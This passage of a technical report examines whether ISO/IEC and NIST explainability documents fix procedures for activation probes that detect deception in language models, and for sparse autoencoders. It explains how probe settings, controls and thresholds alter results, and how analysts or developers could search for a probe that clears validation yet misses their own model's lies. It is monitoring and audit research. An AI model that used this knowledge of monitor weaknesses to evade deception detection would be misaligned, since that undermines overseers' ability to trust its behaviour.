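# What ISO/IEC and NIST explainability standards say about probes and sparse autoencoders

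## What are probes, sparse autoencoders and technical standards?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to let people understand why a system behaves as it does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312) in 2021. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly published a document on explainability, TS 6254, in 2025.

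Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside neural networks, have built tools that analyze a model's internal state directly. Two common ones are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe can use the internal state behind an answer to score how deceptive the answer looks. A sparse autoencoder breaks the internal state into pieces that a person can try to name. Some researchers want these results to count as evidence in audits or in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An auditor who relies on a result needs to know how the analyst obtained it, and in most technical fields a published standard specifies the method.

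### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. The activations for one token at one layer form a vector h, which has thousands of entries in a large model.

The vector depends on both the token and the surrounding text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with two transcripts that differ only in whether the model is given a deceptive or an honest persona. The scored words are the same in both, so any difference in their scores must come from the context.

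A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether the model is lying. Most probes are linear, which means that they compute a weighted sum:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and w·h is the sum of each entry multiplied by its weight. The number b shifts this sum up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), maps the resulting total t to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h extends along it.

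Suppose a toy model's activations have only three entries, and at one token h = (2, −1, 0.5). The probe has weights w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and b = −1.5. The weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.5, adding b gives 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73. If a higher score means "more deceptive" and the cut-off is 0.5, the probe flags this token.

The weights come from training on labelled examples. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, took truthful and deceptive responses, extracted the activations at one layer for each token, and fitted w and b using a standard loss, binary cross-entropy. The loss is −ln(score) when the example is deceptive and −ln(1 − score) when it is honest. The toy token above would have a loss of 0.31 if it were labelled "deceptive" and 1.31 if it were labelled "honest". Training adjusts w and b to reduce the total loss and leaves the language model unchanged.

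At test time, Moustafa and colleagues instead averaged the activations over the whole response and scored the average, with 0.5 as the default cut-off. Suppose the response in the toy case has a second token with h = (0.5, 1, 0.2), which scores about 0.21. The average of the two vectors is (1.25, 0, 0.35), which scores about 0.46. With the same model, text and probe, an analyst who scores each token finds one above the cut-off, while an analyst who averages first finds the response below it.

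"Probe" refers to a family of methods. The simplest one that Moustafa and colleagues tested needs no fitted weights, because w is the average activation on deceptive examples minus the average on truthful ones. Published probes also differ in which tokens' activations they use. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares several, including one trained on the final token of short factual statements, one that uses every token of a factual response except the last five, and one that uses the model's "yes" or "no" answer to a follow-up question.

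A score of 0.73 is a probability only in the sense that the formula produces a number between 0 and 1. Researchers have to check on similar data whether 73% of such cases really are lies. A good score also doesn't reveal how the model works. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that a useful predictor need not correspond to anything the model itself uses. A probe may have found a signal that only correlates with deception in the training examples.

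### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, the analyst must decide in advance what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels to find directions in the activations, and the analyst names them afterwards.

Individual entries of the activation vector h are hard to interpret on their own. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than they have neurons by storing them along overlapping directions, so each entry takes part in many unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features by rewriting h as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set.

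It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In the form that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out (with the letters changed here to match the probe), they are:

encoder: z = σ(Eh + a)

decoder: ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix E, adds a list of offsets a, and applies a function σ that sets small or negative values to zero. The result, z, is a long list of mostly zeros. The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix, D, and adds offsets c to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column of D is a direction, and the set of directions is called the dictionary. A direction together with its entry in z is called a latent, and the latent is active on a token when that entry is above zero.

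Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the m latents. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. With a higher λ, the autoencoder approximates each activation using fewer latents, usually less accurately.

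Suppose the dictionary has eight latents and we encode the toy activation h = (2, −1, 0.5) again. The encoder gives two latents non-zero values, 2 for the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and 0.5 for the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). With no offsets, the decoder produces (1.9, −1.2, 0.4). The reconstruction error is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06, and with λ = 0.1 the sparsity penalty is 0.25, for a loss of 0.31. The 0.06 measures the part of the activation that this dictionary leaves unexplained, which an analyst who reads only the latents will not see.

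Real dictionaries are far larger. For a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with targets of 80 or 160 active at a time. They used a newer loss that penalizes the number of active latents instead of the sum of their sizes. In the toy example, that penalty would be 2λ, one λ for each active latent. They also trained separate autoencoders for different layers and for different sites within a layer. Each dictionary is therefore specific to one place in one model, and latent 4,012 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 4,012 in another.

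Training does not label the latents. To label one, an analyst or a second language model typically reads the passages on which it is most active and writes a short description of what they share, such as "legal disclaimers". An analyst can also start with a behaviour and search for latents related to it. To find latents for refusal, He and colleagues took an example in which the model declines to help with hacking, passed the activations on the model's reply through the autoencoder, and looked for latents that were active often and strongly. They then tested selected latents and found that turning them up made the model refuse.

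Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. Support is weak if the label rests only on selected passages where the latent is active. It is stronger if the label predicts activity on unseen examples, including ones where the latent should be inactive. The strongest support comes from near misses and counterexamples, and from showing that the label does not fit similar latents equally well. This seems right, and it means that the training procedure does less to guarantee the label, which is the readable part of the output, than any other part.

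Moustafa and colleagues combined the two tools by passing activations through a sparse autoencoder and training probes on the resulting latents. Both are mechanistic tools, meaning methods that work on a model's internal computation. Another is circuit discovery, a search for the small part of a network that produces a given behaviour. A common way to do this is to run the model on an altered prompt, restore one component's activations to their values on the original prompt, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns.

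### Kinds of document

In everyday speech, people call several kinds of publication "standards". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through committees of national standards bodies. Their *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedures for this work, including how each kind of document is approved and what it may contain.

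| Document | Approval | Can it contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of the votes of participating national bodies, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Yes |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Two-thirds of the votes of participating national bodies | Yes, though it need not |
| Technical Report (TR) | Simple majority of the votes of participating national bodies | No |
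| NIST interagency report | NIST's own review, with no vote of national bodies | It normally presents research or background and sets none |

A Technical Specification is published instead of a full International Standard when the subject is still under development or the draft fell short of the votes needed. ISO describes it as a document for immediate use and feedback that may later become an International Standard. The *Directives* allow competing Technical Specifications to offer different technical solutions, provided none conflicts with an existing International Standard. A Technical Report contains only information, such as a survey of the state of the art or the reasons behind a standard, and may not include even recommendations.

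The relevant committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the artificial intelligence subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. It dates from 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, according to ISO. Its work includes trustworthiness, data and the testing of AI systems. It is also responsible for guiding other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

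NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that researches measurement and publishes technical guidance, but it is not a regulator. Its interagency reports are a publication series, mostly of research findings and background for specialists.

### Requirements, guidance and conformity

A document's type limits how much it can require, and its verbs show what it does require. In ISO/IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility. This report treats recommendations as guidance, along with plain description, because an organisation can claim conformity without following them.

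Two invented sentences show the difference. "The analyst shall record the layer from which the activations come" is a requirement, so a laboratory that kept no such record could not claim to conform. "The analyst should repeat the test at a second layer" is guidance, so a laboratory could skip the second test and still conform, though it might have to explain the omission to a customer.

A product or organisation conforms to a standard when it meets every requirement that applies. Conformity assessment checks this, and can be done by the maker of a product or by a third party. It needs definite requirements, so an auditor cannot fail anybody against a document that contains only guidance. A "shall" requirement can also leave technical choices open. If a standard said that an organisation shall document its explanation methods, the organisation would have to keep records, but the analyst could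 still choose any layer, tokens and cut-off for a probe.

The lack of shared rules for probes and sparse autoencoders already causes problems in research. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has not yet established a standardised system for auditing its experiments. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared because their methods differed.

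The usual remedy for disagreements of this sort is a written operating procedure that specifies steps, settings, controls and pass marks so that two competent analysts can run a tool in the same way. Has ISO/IEC, NIST or anyone else published such a procedure for probes or sparse autoencoders?

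## What would an operating procedure for these tools have to fix?

An operating procedure has to specify every choice that competent analysts could make differently and that could change the result. One run of a deception probe and one use of a sparse autoencoder show most of these choices, which lead to six tests for any published document.

### A run of a deception probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model lied in a set of interviews, and an analyst checks the transcripts with a probe. The analyst has to choose the model version, layer, token rule, training examples, regularisation strength, control data, threshold and report format.

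Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe a typical run. They placed an instruction to be honest or to deceive before short factual statements, and trained a probe on one layer's activations to tell which instruction the model had received. They scored each new answer by averaging the probe's score over the answer's tokens. They then set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests.

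A procedure would have to name the exact model version and list the updates that call for a new check, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model and developers keep updating their models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties, including harmfulness and the presence of personal data, and ran them unchanged after up to twelve kinds of update. Duan measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, reduced it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Deception was not among the four properties, so the rates for a lie detector may differ.

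A probe's performance depends on the layer it reads. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo and Yoo, 2025), deception probes did little better than guessing in early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly after that. No single layer number suits every model. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probes for a model's true-or-false answer peaked around layer 14 in one model and layer 21 in another. A procedure could instead fix a rule for choosing the layer, but the rule also affects the result. For one probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, taking the earliest layer with the best validation score led to layer 4, where AUROC on the study's main role-play test was 0.65. Selecting the layer on a separate role-play dataset led to layer 22, where AUROC on the same test was 0.86.

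The token rule covers which tokens the analyst trains on and how they combine scores on a new answer. Two teams can follow the same method and still choose different tokens. Cooney and colleagues and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) both built on a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Cooney and colleagues cut the last five words from each training statement and used the last five tokens of what remained. Natarajan and colleagues cut the last five tokens and used all the others.

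*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists four simple rules for scoring: the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the last token, and the highest mean over any short window. In an invented example, a 1,000-token answer has a ten-token lie in the middle. Before the sigmoid, the probe's output is 5 on each token of the lie and −1 on every other token. The mean is −0.94, which gives a score of 0.28 after the sigmoid, and the last token scores 0.27. The maximum and the best ten-token window both score 0.99. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes for cyberattack requests did poorly on long inputs when trained on short ones, and they got better results by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

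Training examples may matter more than anything else on the list. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes while varying the layer, the token rule, the factual statements and the pair of instructions. One instruction in the standard pair was "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaced "an honest" with "a deceptive". The choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, against 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the token rule. The figure for layers is probably low because the sweep covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, none of them early. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the standard pair gave an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, and a pair written about that kind of lie gave 0.70. A procedure would therefore need to supply the wording of the instructions, because asking only for "honest and deceptive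 examples" would leave the most influential choice to whoever trains the probe.

Some probes use the activations on the model's "yes" or "no" reply to a question added after its answer. Cooney and colleagues trained one such probe with the question "did you lie?" and another with a question about whether the model had been honest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly. Between the two probes, median balanced accuracy across all the models fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, but DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 0.87 to 0.73.

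A shared training set would remove some of this variation. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides 163,016 labelled transcripts, with an estimated 0.74% of the labels wrong. Its most powerful type of probe is a small neural network that combines six layers and many tokens. An instruction to "record the layer" would not work for a probe that uses six, so a procedure also has to specify the type of probe.

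Analysts regularise a probe by adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss, to stop the probe from fitting accidents of the training examples. The common "ridge" penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, and the analyst picks λ. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that the behaviour of probes with a sigmoid output depends heavily on this choice. Accuracy alone may not reveal a bad choice. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested probes that predict a quantity instead of a yes or no. Without a penalty, the probes predicted well, but changing the activations along their directions had little effect on the model. Ridge probes did find directions that affected the model when the researchers chose λ for that purpose. This may not matter to an analyst who only wants an alarm, but it should matter to one who claims that the model uses the direction.

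Control data help to show whether the probe detects lies or something that usually accompanies them. One control in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses an instruction to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and compares a true answer that disobeys it, (13), with a false answer that obeys it, [11]. All but one of the earlier probes mostly rated the true answers as more likely to be lies, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39, which suggests that they had learned to detect disobedience. The exception scored 0 on a different control. Responses that state nothing at all can also serve as a control. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could still distinguish responses given under an honest instruction from those given under a deceptive one, even when the responses stated nothing, so success at distinguishing them doesn't show that a probe detects lies. Lan and colleagues also recommend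 running the method on a random model or with scrambled labels, where a sound method should do badly.

An operating procedure would have to fix how the threshold is set, because the threshold determines which scores raise an alarm. When Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they found that the paper and its released code set the threshold differently. According to the paper, each ordinary answer gets one average score, and the threshold is set so that 1% of answers exceed it. The code pools the scores of individual tokens from all the answers and sets the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceed it. When the paper's method replaced the code's, the share of lies detected on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

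A procedure also has to state how many honest examples are needed to set the threshold. If an analyst sets it at the highest score among m honest examples, it may be too low because the sample happened to contain only low scorers. The chance that all m score below the level that 5% of honest answers exceed is 0.95^m. This first drops below 5% at m = 59, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives as the minimum for certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. For a 1% rate, the same formula gives 299. Even a threshold set with enough examples may become unreliable when the model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a harmful-prompt probe and its threshold fixed while the model changed. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC moved by less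 than 0.006.

The last choice is what to report. One of Gao's monitors, which predicted whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted by an attacker, had an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did obey. A report that gave only the AUROC would have hidden this. The report must also define a case. If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each step, and a task has ten independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. Gao proposes that every claim about a monitor state eight things:

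- what the monitor predicts
- what information a rival method without activations would have
- which cases must stay together when the analyst splits the data
- when the monitor takes its score
- what counts as one case
- which rival method it has to beat
- how the analyst set the threshold
- what the monitor and its alarms cost

### A use of a sparse autoencoder

An analyst who wants to report that a latent for deception stayed inactive throughout the interviews has to choose the layer, dictionary width, sparsity, training text, seed, labelling method, firing threshold and causal check. Downloading a finished dictionary means accepting someone else's choices for the first five.

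*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a study of models that control robots, records several such decisions. In one 36-layer model, the researchers trained dictionaries at layers 12, 22 and 30, and reported layer 22 because it yielded the most named concepts. This is a sensible way to explore a model, but it would be a problem in an audit, because the analyst would be choosing the layer after seeing the results, and a concept missing from layer 22 might have appeared at layer 12.

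The width is the number of latents in the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the analyst picks this number without knowing how many features the model has. There is therefore no correct width to look up. The robot study used four times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which examined models that outline structures in medical images, compared multiples of 8, 16 and 32 and preferred 16. The smallest dictionaries gave broad latents that were hard to interpret. The largest split features and left many latents that never became active. If "deception" is a single latent in one dictionary and five narrower ones in another, "the deception latent was inactive" means something different in each.

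Sparsity raises a similar difficulty. *Position* (2025) reports tests on artificial data in which each example contained exactly eight true features. Recovery was best when the dictionary also used eight latents at a time. With fewer, training had to merge true features or leave some out. Using more than eight did less damage. Nobody knows the right number for a real model. Copying the penalty weight λ from one run to the next isn't enough either. In the robot study, one value of λ gave very different numbers of active latents at different layers, so the researchers aimed for a count instead, about 50 in one model and about 80 in another. A procedure would also do better to fix the number of active latents than to fix λ.

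The procedure would have to fix the training text, because it determines which features the dictionary can learn. *Position* found that the features a dictionary could learn depended on its size relative to the mix of features in the data. A dictionary trained on encyclopedia articles might contain no latent for a sales agent's half-truths. The analyst may also have to prepare the activations. In one robot model, every activation vector contained the same large offset, which made up 88% to 95% of its length. With the offset present, no value of λ gave about 50 active latents. The procedure would also have to fix the random seed, which sets the starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that dictionaries from different seeds only partly overlap.

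Once the dictionary is ready, the analyst has to find the latent that stands for deception. Under Lamsiyah and colleagues' grading of labels, a description based on a few selected passages is weak support. A procedure would have to specify who or what writes the description, from which passages, and how well it must predict the latent's activity on new passages, including near misses.

The firing threshold is the level at which the analyst counts the latent as active. A threshold of zero includes very weak activity, which may mean little, but a higher one misses more cases. A latent can also be inactive when its concept is present. Lan and colleagues warn of absorption, in which a more specific latent is active in place of a general one on some examples. If a dictionary has one latent for deception and another for insurance fraud, a transcript about a false insurance claim may activate the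 fraud latent while the deception latent stays at zero. Lan and colleagues recommend measuring recall, the share of known examples on which the latent is active. Recall matters most for a claim that something is absent. If the latent is active on only 60% of known lies, its inactivity on one transcript is weak evidence of honesty.

Finally, a causal check, such as turning the latent up, tests whether the latent influences the model's behaviour or merely accompanies it. Lan and colleagues note that the ranking of important components can flip depending on whether the analyst measures probabilities or the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A procedure would therefore have to name the measure and state how large a change counts as influence.

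### How the choices multiply

Suppose a model has 30 layers, and the analyst can choose among three token rules and four training sets. That allows 30 × 3 × 4 = 360 different probes for one claim. Three regularisation strengths and two ways of setting the threshold raise the total to 2,160. For a sparse autoencoder on the same model, three widths, three sparsity levels and five seeds give 30 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 1,350 dictionaries before the analyst labels any latents.

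Many of these probes will behave alike, but having so many still lets an analyst search for a desired answer. Suppose none of the 360 probes can detect lies, and each has a 5% chance of passing a validation test by luck. On average, 18 will pass. An analyst who tries them all and reports only the best one will appear to have a working lie detector. A developer who wants a clean audit could likewise search for a probe that passes validation but doesn't flag the developer's own model. A procedure can prevent this by fixing the settings before the analyst sees results, or by requiring the analyst to report every version tried.

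### Six tests for a document

The tests are:

1. Does the document cover the tool, either by name or through a definition that includes it?
2. Does it fix the materials: the model version, the training data and the control data?
3. Does it fix the settings, such as the layer, token rule and regularisation of a probe, or the width, sparsity and firing threshold of a sparse autoencoder?
4. Does it demand control runs, and state what result to expect from each?
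5. Does it set acceptable error rates and a pass mark, including the number of examples needed to measure them?
6. Does it prescribe what the analyst must report, and require a second analyst to repeat the run?

A procedure can fix a setting by giving a rule instead of a number. The best layer differs between models, so the procedure could give a rule for finding it, provided that two analysts who follow the rule on the same model choose the same layer. "Select a suitable layer" would fail that test. Requiring a second analyst has practical value, since the mismatch in the 2025 threshold code was found only when another team re-implemented the method.

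A document may pass some of these tests and fail others. It might set a strict limit on false alarms without mentioning probes. A pass counts for less if the provision is guidance rather than a requirement. Even a document that passed all six tests would not make a tool valid. Two analysts could follow the same procedure, get the same score, and both mistake disobedience for lying because the procedure prescribed the wrong controls.

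The tests are also stricter than some researchers would want. Lan and colleagues favour minimal guidelines that restrict analysts only where there is a strong reason to, and they warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. That is reasonable for research, where trying different settings is part of the work, but an auditor who has to compare results from two laboratories needs stricter guidelines.

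## What do NIST's four principles specify?

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312; Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties for AI systems that must provide explanations. It organises the principles around the people who receive explanations, and states that its focus is not on algorithms or computations. It therefore gives very little guidance on running a probe, but it describes one closely related method and surveys several tests that an analyst could adapt.

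### The principles and their terms

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. They define the output as the outcome or action that a system produces when it performs a task, such as a loan decision, a list of recommended films or the navigation of a self-driving car, and the process as the procedures, design and workflow behind the system, including its documentation and information about its data.

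The four principles are:

- **Explanation:** the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- **Meaningful:** the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- **Explanation Accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process or both.
- **Knowledge Limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

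Phillips and colleagues treat the three principles other than Explanation as properties of explanations, because a system must give an explanation before anyone can judge it. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason, when it relied on the applicant's address. The system satisfies the Explanation principle because it gives a reason, and the Meaningful principle because the applicant understands that reason, but it fails Explanation Accuracy because the reason is not the one it used.

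Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment is correct. Even if the bank was right to reject this applicant, the stated reason would still be false. The distinction matters for probes because most published results measure how often the probe predicts the label correctly.

Knowledge Limits fits the scheme less neatly because its wording restricts when a system may operate rather than describing an explanation. NIST's example is a program that identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program could reply that it found no bird. If a picture of a bird is too blurry, the program could report the poor quality instead of guessing a species. These replies explain why the user gets no identification, which is probably why NIST included the principle.

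### What NIST leaves open

None of the principles specifies a measurement. The Explanation principle sets no metric of quality, and Phillips and colleagues chose a broad definition so that it would fit many kinds of system. An explanation satisfies this principle even if it is wrong or unintelligible. Whether an explanation satisfies the Meaningful principle depends on its audience, its purpose and how much experience a person has had with the system. Phillips and colleagues describe measuring this principle as ongoing work.

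The Explanation Accuracy principle "allows for flexibility in explanation accuracy metrics", and Phillips and colleagues add that such metrics may not be universal. They point out that a neuroscience professor explains a finding in more detail to a colleague than to an undergraduate, and that the shorter version may suit the student better. For Knowledge Limits, they don't state how much confidence is sufficient. They also leave this principle out of their chapter on evaluation because they knew of little work on how to test it.

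Phillips and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and call the principles a roadmap for NIST's future measurement and evaluation work. In NIST's announcement of the draft, Phillips said he didn't think anyone yet knew the right benchmarks for explainability. It makes sense to decide what to measure before deciding how, but an auditor can't check a system against a roadmap. NIST also proposes the principles only for systems intended or required to be explainable, and Phillips and colleagues expect practical needs to influence whether people address or dismiss a principle.

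### What changed after public comment

NIST published the draft in August 2020 and accepted comments until 15 October. ComplexDiscovery, a research and publishing organisation, reprinted the draft's four principles in *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020). NIST reworded all four in the final version.

| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final version, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
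| Explanation | Evidence or reasons accompany every output | The system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for outputs, processes or both |
| Meaningful | Individual users can understand the explanation | The intended audience can understand it |
| Explanation Accuracy | The explanation matches the process that generated the output | It matches the reason for the output, the system's process or both |
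| Knowledge Limits | The system operates only under its design conditions *or* when it is confident enough | It operates only under its design conditions *and* when it is confident enough |

The change from "or" to "and" in Knowledge Limits is an improvement because the draft, read literally, would let a system operate outside its design conditions as long as its confidence was high enough. High confidence doesn't show that a system is operating within those conditions, since a probe can produce a score of 0.99 on text unlike anything in its training data.

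The other changes mostly loosened the principles. Google (2020) had objected that requiring evidence for all outputs seemed to mean every system must explain itself. It suggested that a general account of how a system works, or an external analysis with a technique such as TCAV, could sometimes be more useful. It also argued that a person could not understand an explanation that correctly reflected how all 175 billion weights in the language model GPT-3 interact, so it expected most useful explanations to simplify. In the final version, Phillips and colleagues accept explanations of processes as well as outputs, and acknowledge that some AI systems may not need explanations.

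The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, asked whether an explanation had to suit each individual user or a group of users, such as doctors. The final version of the principle refers to the intended audience, which can be a group. The Center also objected to making systems responsible for recognising their own limits. It argued that developers can't foresee every use, so only the organisation operating a system can verify that conditions are suitable. NIST did not shift this responsibility to operators.

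Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, asked what NIST expected readers to do with the document and how the explanation methods it listed related to the four principles. They gave the example of a regression with thousands of variables. NIST classed regressions as self-explanatory, but one that large might fail the Meaningful principle because a person could hardly understand it.

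In the final version, NIST partly answers them by grouping evaluation studies by the principle each one tests, but it doesn't apply all four principles to any single method. Haga and Vickers also asked what an explanation should contain, and suggested the data used to train the model, the model's assumptions and how its outputs compare with performance measures. A list like that could have become the start of a reporting rule for audits, but NIST kept the broad definition.

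### TCAV, a close relative of the probe

NISTIR 8312 divides explanation methods into models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, and post-hoc methods, which analysts apply to a model that is hard to read. Many post-hoc methods need only inputs and outputs. LIME, for example, makes small changes to an input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) also uses the network's activations.

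TCAV measures whether a concept that people understand influences a network's classifications. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, contrasts it with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed to a result. If a network classifies a picture of a person as "doctor", a saliency map may highlight part of the person, while TCAV can test whether the concept "woman" mattered to the classification.

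Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras, an analyst would:

1. Collect images of stripes and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.
3. Take the classifier's normal vector, which is at right angles to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the stripes. This is the concept activation vector, v.
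4. For each zebra image, calculate how the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along v. This rate of change is the directional derivative, S = g·v, where g lists how quickly the zebra score rises with each entry of the activations.
5. Calculate the share of zebra images for which S is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with other random images, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from those for random "concepts".

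Suppose a toy network has three activations at the chosen layer, with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and, for one zebra image, g = (0.5, −0.1, 2.0). Then S = 0.30 − 0.08 + 0 = 0.22. Because S is positive, moving the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The third activation has the largest effect on the zebra score, but it doesn't affect S because v has no component along it. If S is positive for 85 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.85. The last step is needed because a random direction could also produce a high score by chance.

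The first three steps are the same as training a linear probe, and v is the probe's list of weights w, apart from its length. An analyst with a deception probe usually stops there and uses w to score new answers. TCAV also measures whether the network's output is sensitive to the direction, so unlike a probe score alone, its result gives some evidence about what the network uses.

Phillips and colleagues describe TCAV in three sentences. They say that it represents a network's state as a linear weighting of human-friendly concepts, and that researchers have used it to see how colours influence image classifiers. They don't mention the random images, the layer, the directional derivative, the share of positive cases or the t-test. Their citation for TCAV is to a paper by Zintgraf and colleagues on a different method. Their description is also imprecise, because TCAV learns a direction for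 each concept separately and doesn't rewrite the network's state as a weighted sum of concepts, which a sparse autoencoder comes closer to doing.

The missing details can change the result. In its review of the paper, appliedAI TransferLab cautions that concept vectors depend heavily on the random images. If few of the people in those images wear suits, a vector meant to represent "male" could instead represent "person in a suit".

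Analysts can also calculate the final TCAV score in more than one way, so two analysts could report a "TCAV score" for the same network and reach opposite conclusions. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept-based tools, defines a version that averages the values of S instead of counting the positive ones. Suppose S is 0.01 for 90 zebra images and −0.5 for the other 10. The share of positive values is 0.90, which suggests that stripes help the network recognise zebras, but the average is −0.041, which suggests that they hinder it.

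NISTIR 8312 does not describe TCAV, the method in it that most resembles a probe, in enough detail for an analyst to run it. The report surveys a large field, so it can't describe every method in full.

### Tests of explanation accuracy

Burt and Hall (2020) of bnh.ai, a firm that gives legal and technical advice on AI, made the most direct request for a procedure. In *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, they wrote that the Explanation Accuracy principle came "tantalizingly close" to what companies needed but gave no concrete way to assess accuracy. Organisations feared spending years and millions of dollars on a technique and then learning that it was inaccurate or that regulators would not accept it.

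Burt and Hall offered three checks from their own work. An analyst can test an explanation method on simulated data, where the true causes of the outcome are known. The analyst can also compare the method's explanations with those from a more transparent model. The third check is to make small changes to the model or data and see whether the explanations stay stable. Burt and Hall also listed three papers that the draft had left out.

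The final version cites two of the three papers and surveys about a dozen studies in its section on explanation accuracy, but it doesn't include the check on simulated data. Phillips and colleagues don't recommend any of the tests they describe, but several could be applied to probes and sparse autoencoders.

**Deletion.** Samek and colleagues gradually deleted the pixels that an explanation rated as most important, and measured how much the classification score changed. If it hardly changes, the explanation probably picked the wrong pixels. For a probe, the analyst can delete its direction from the activations:

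h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

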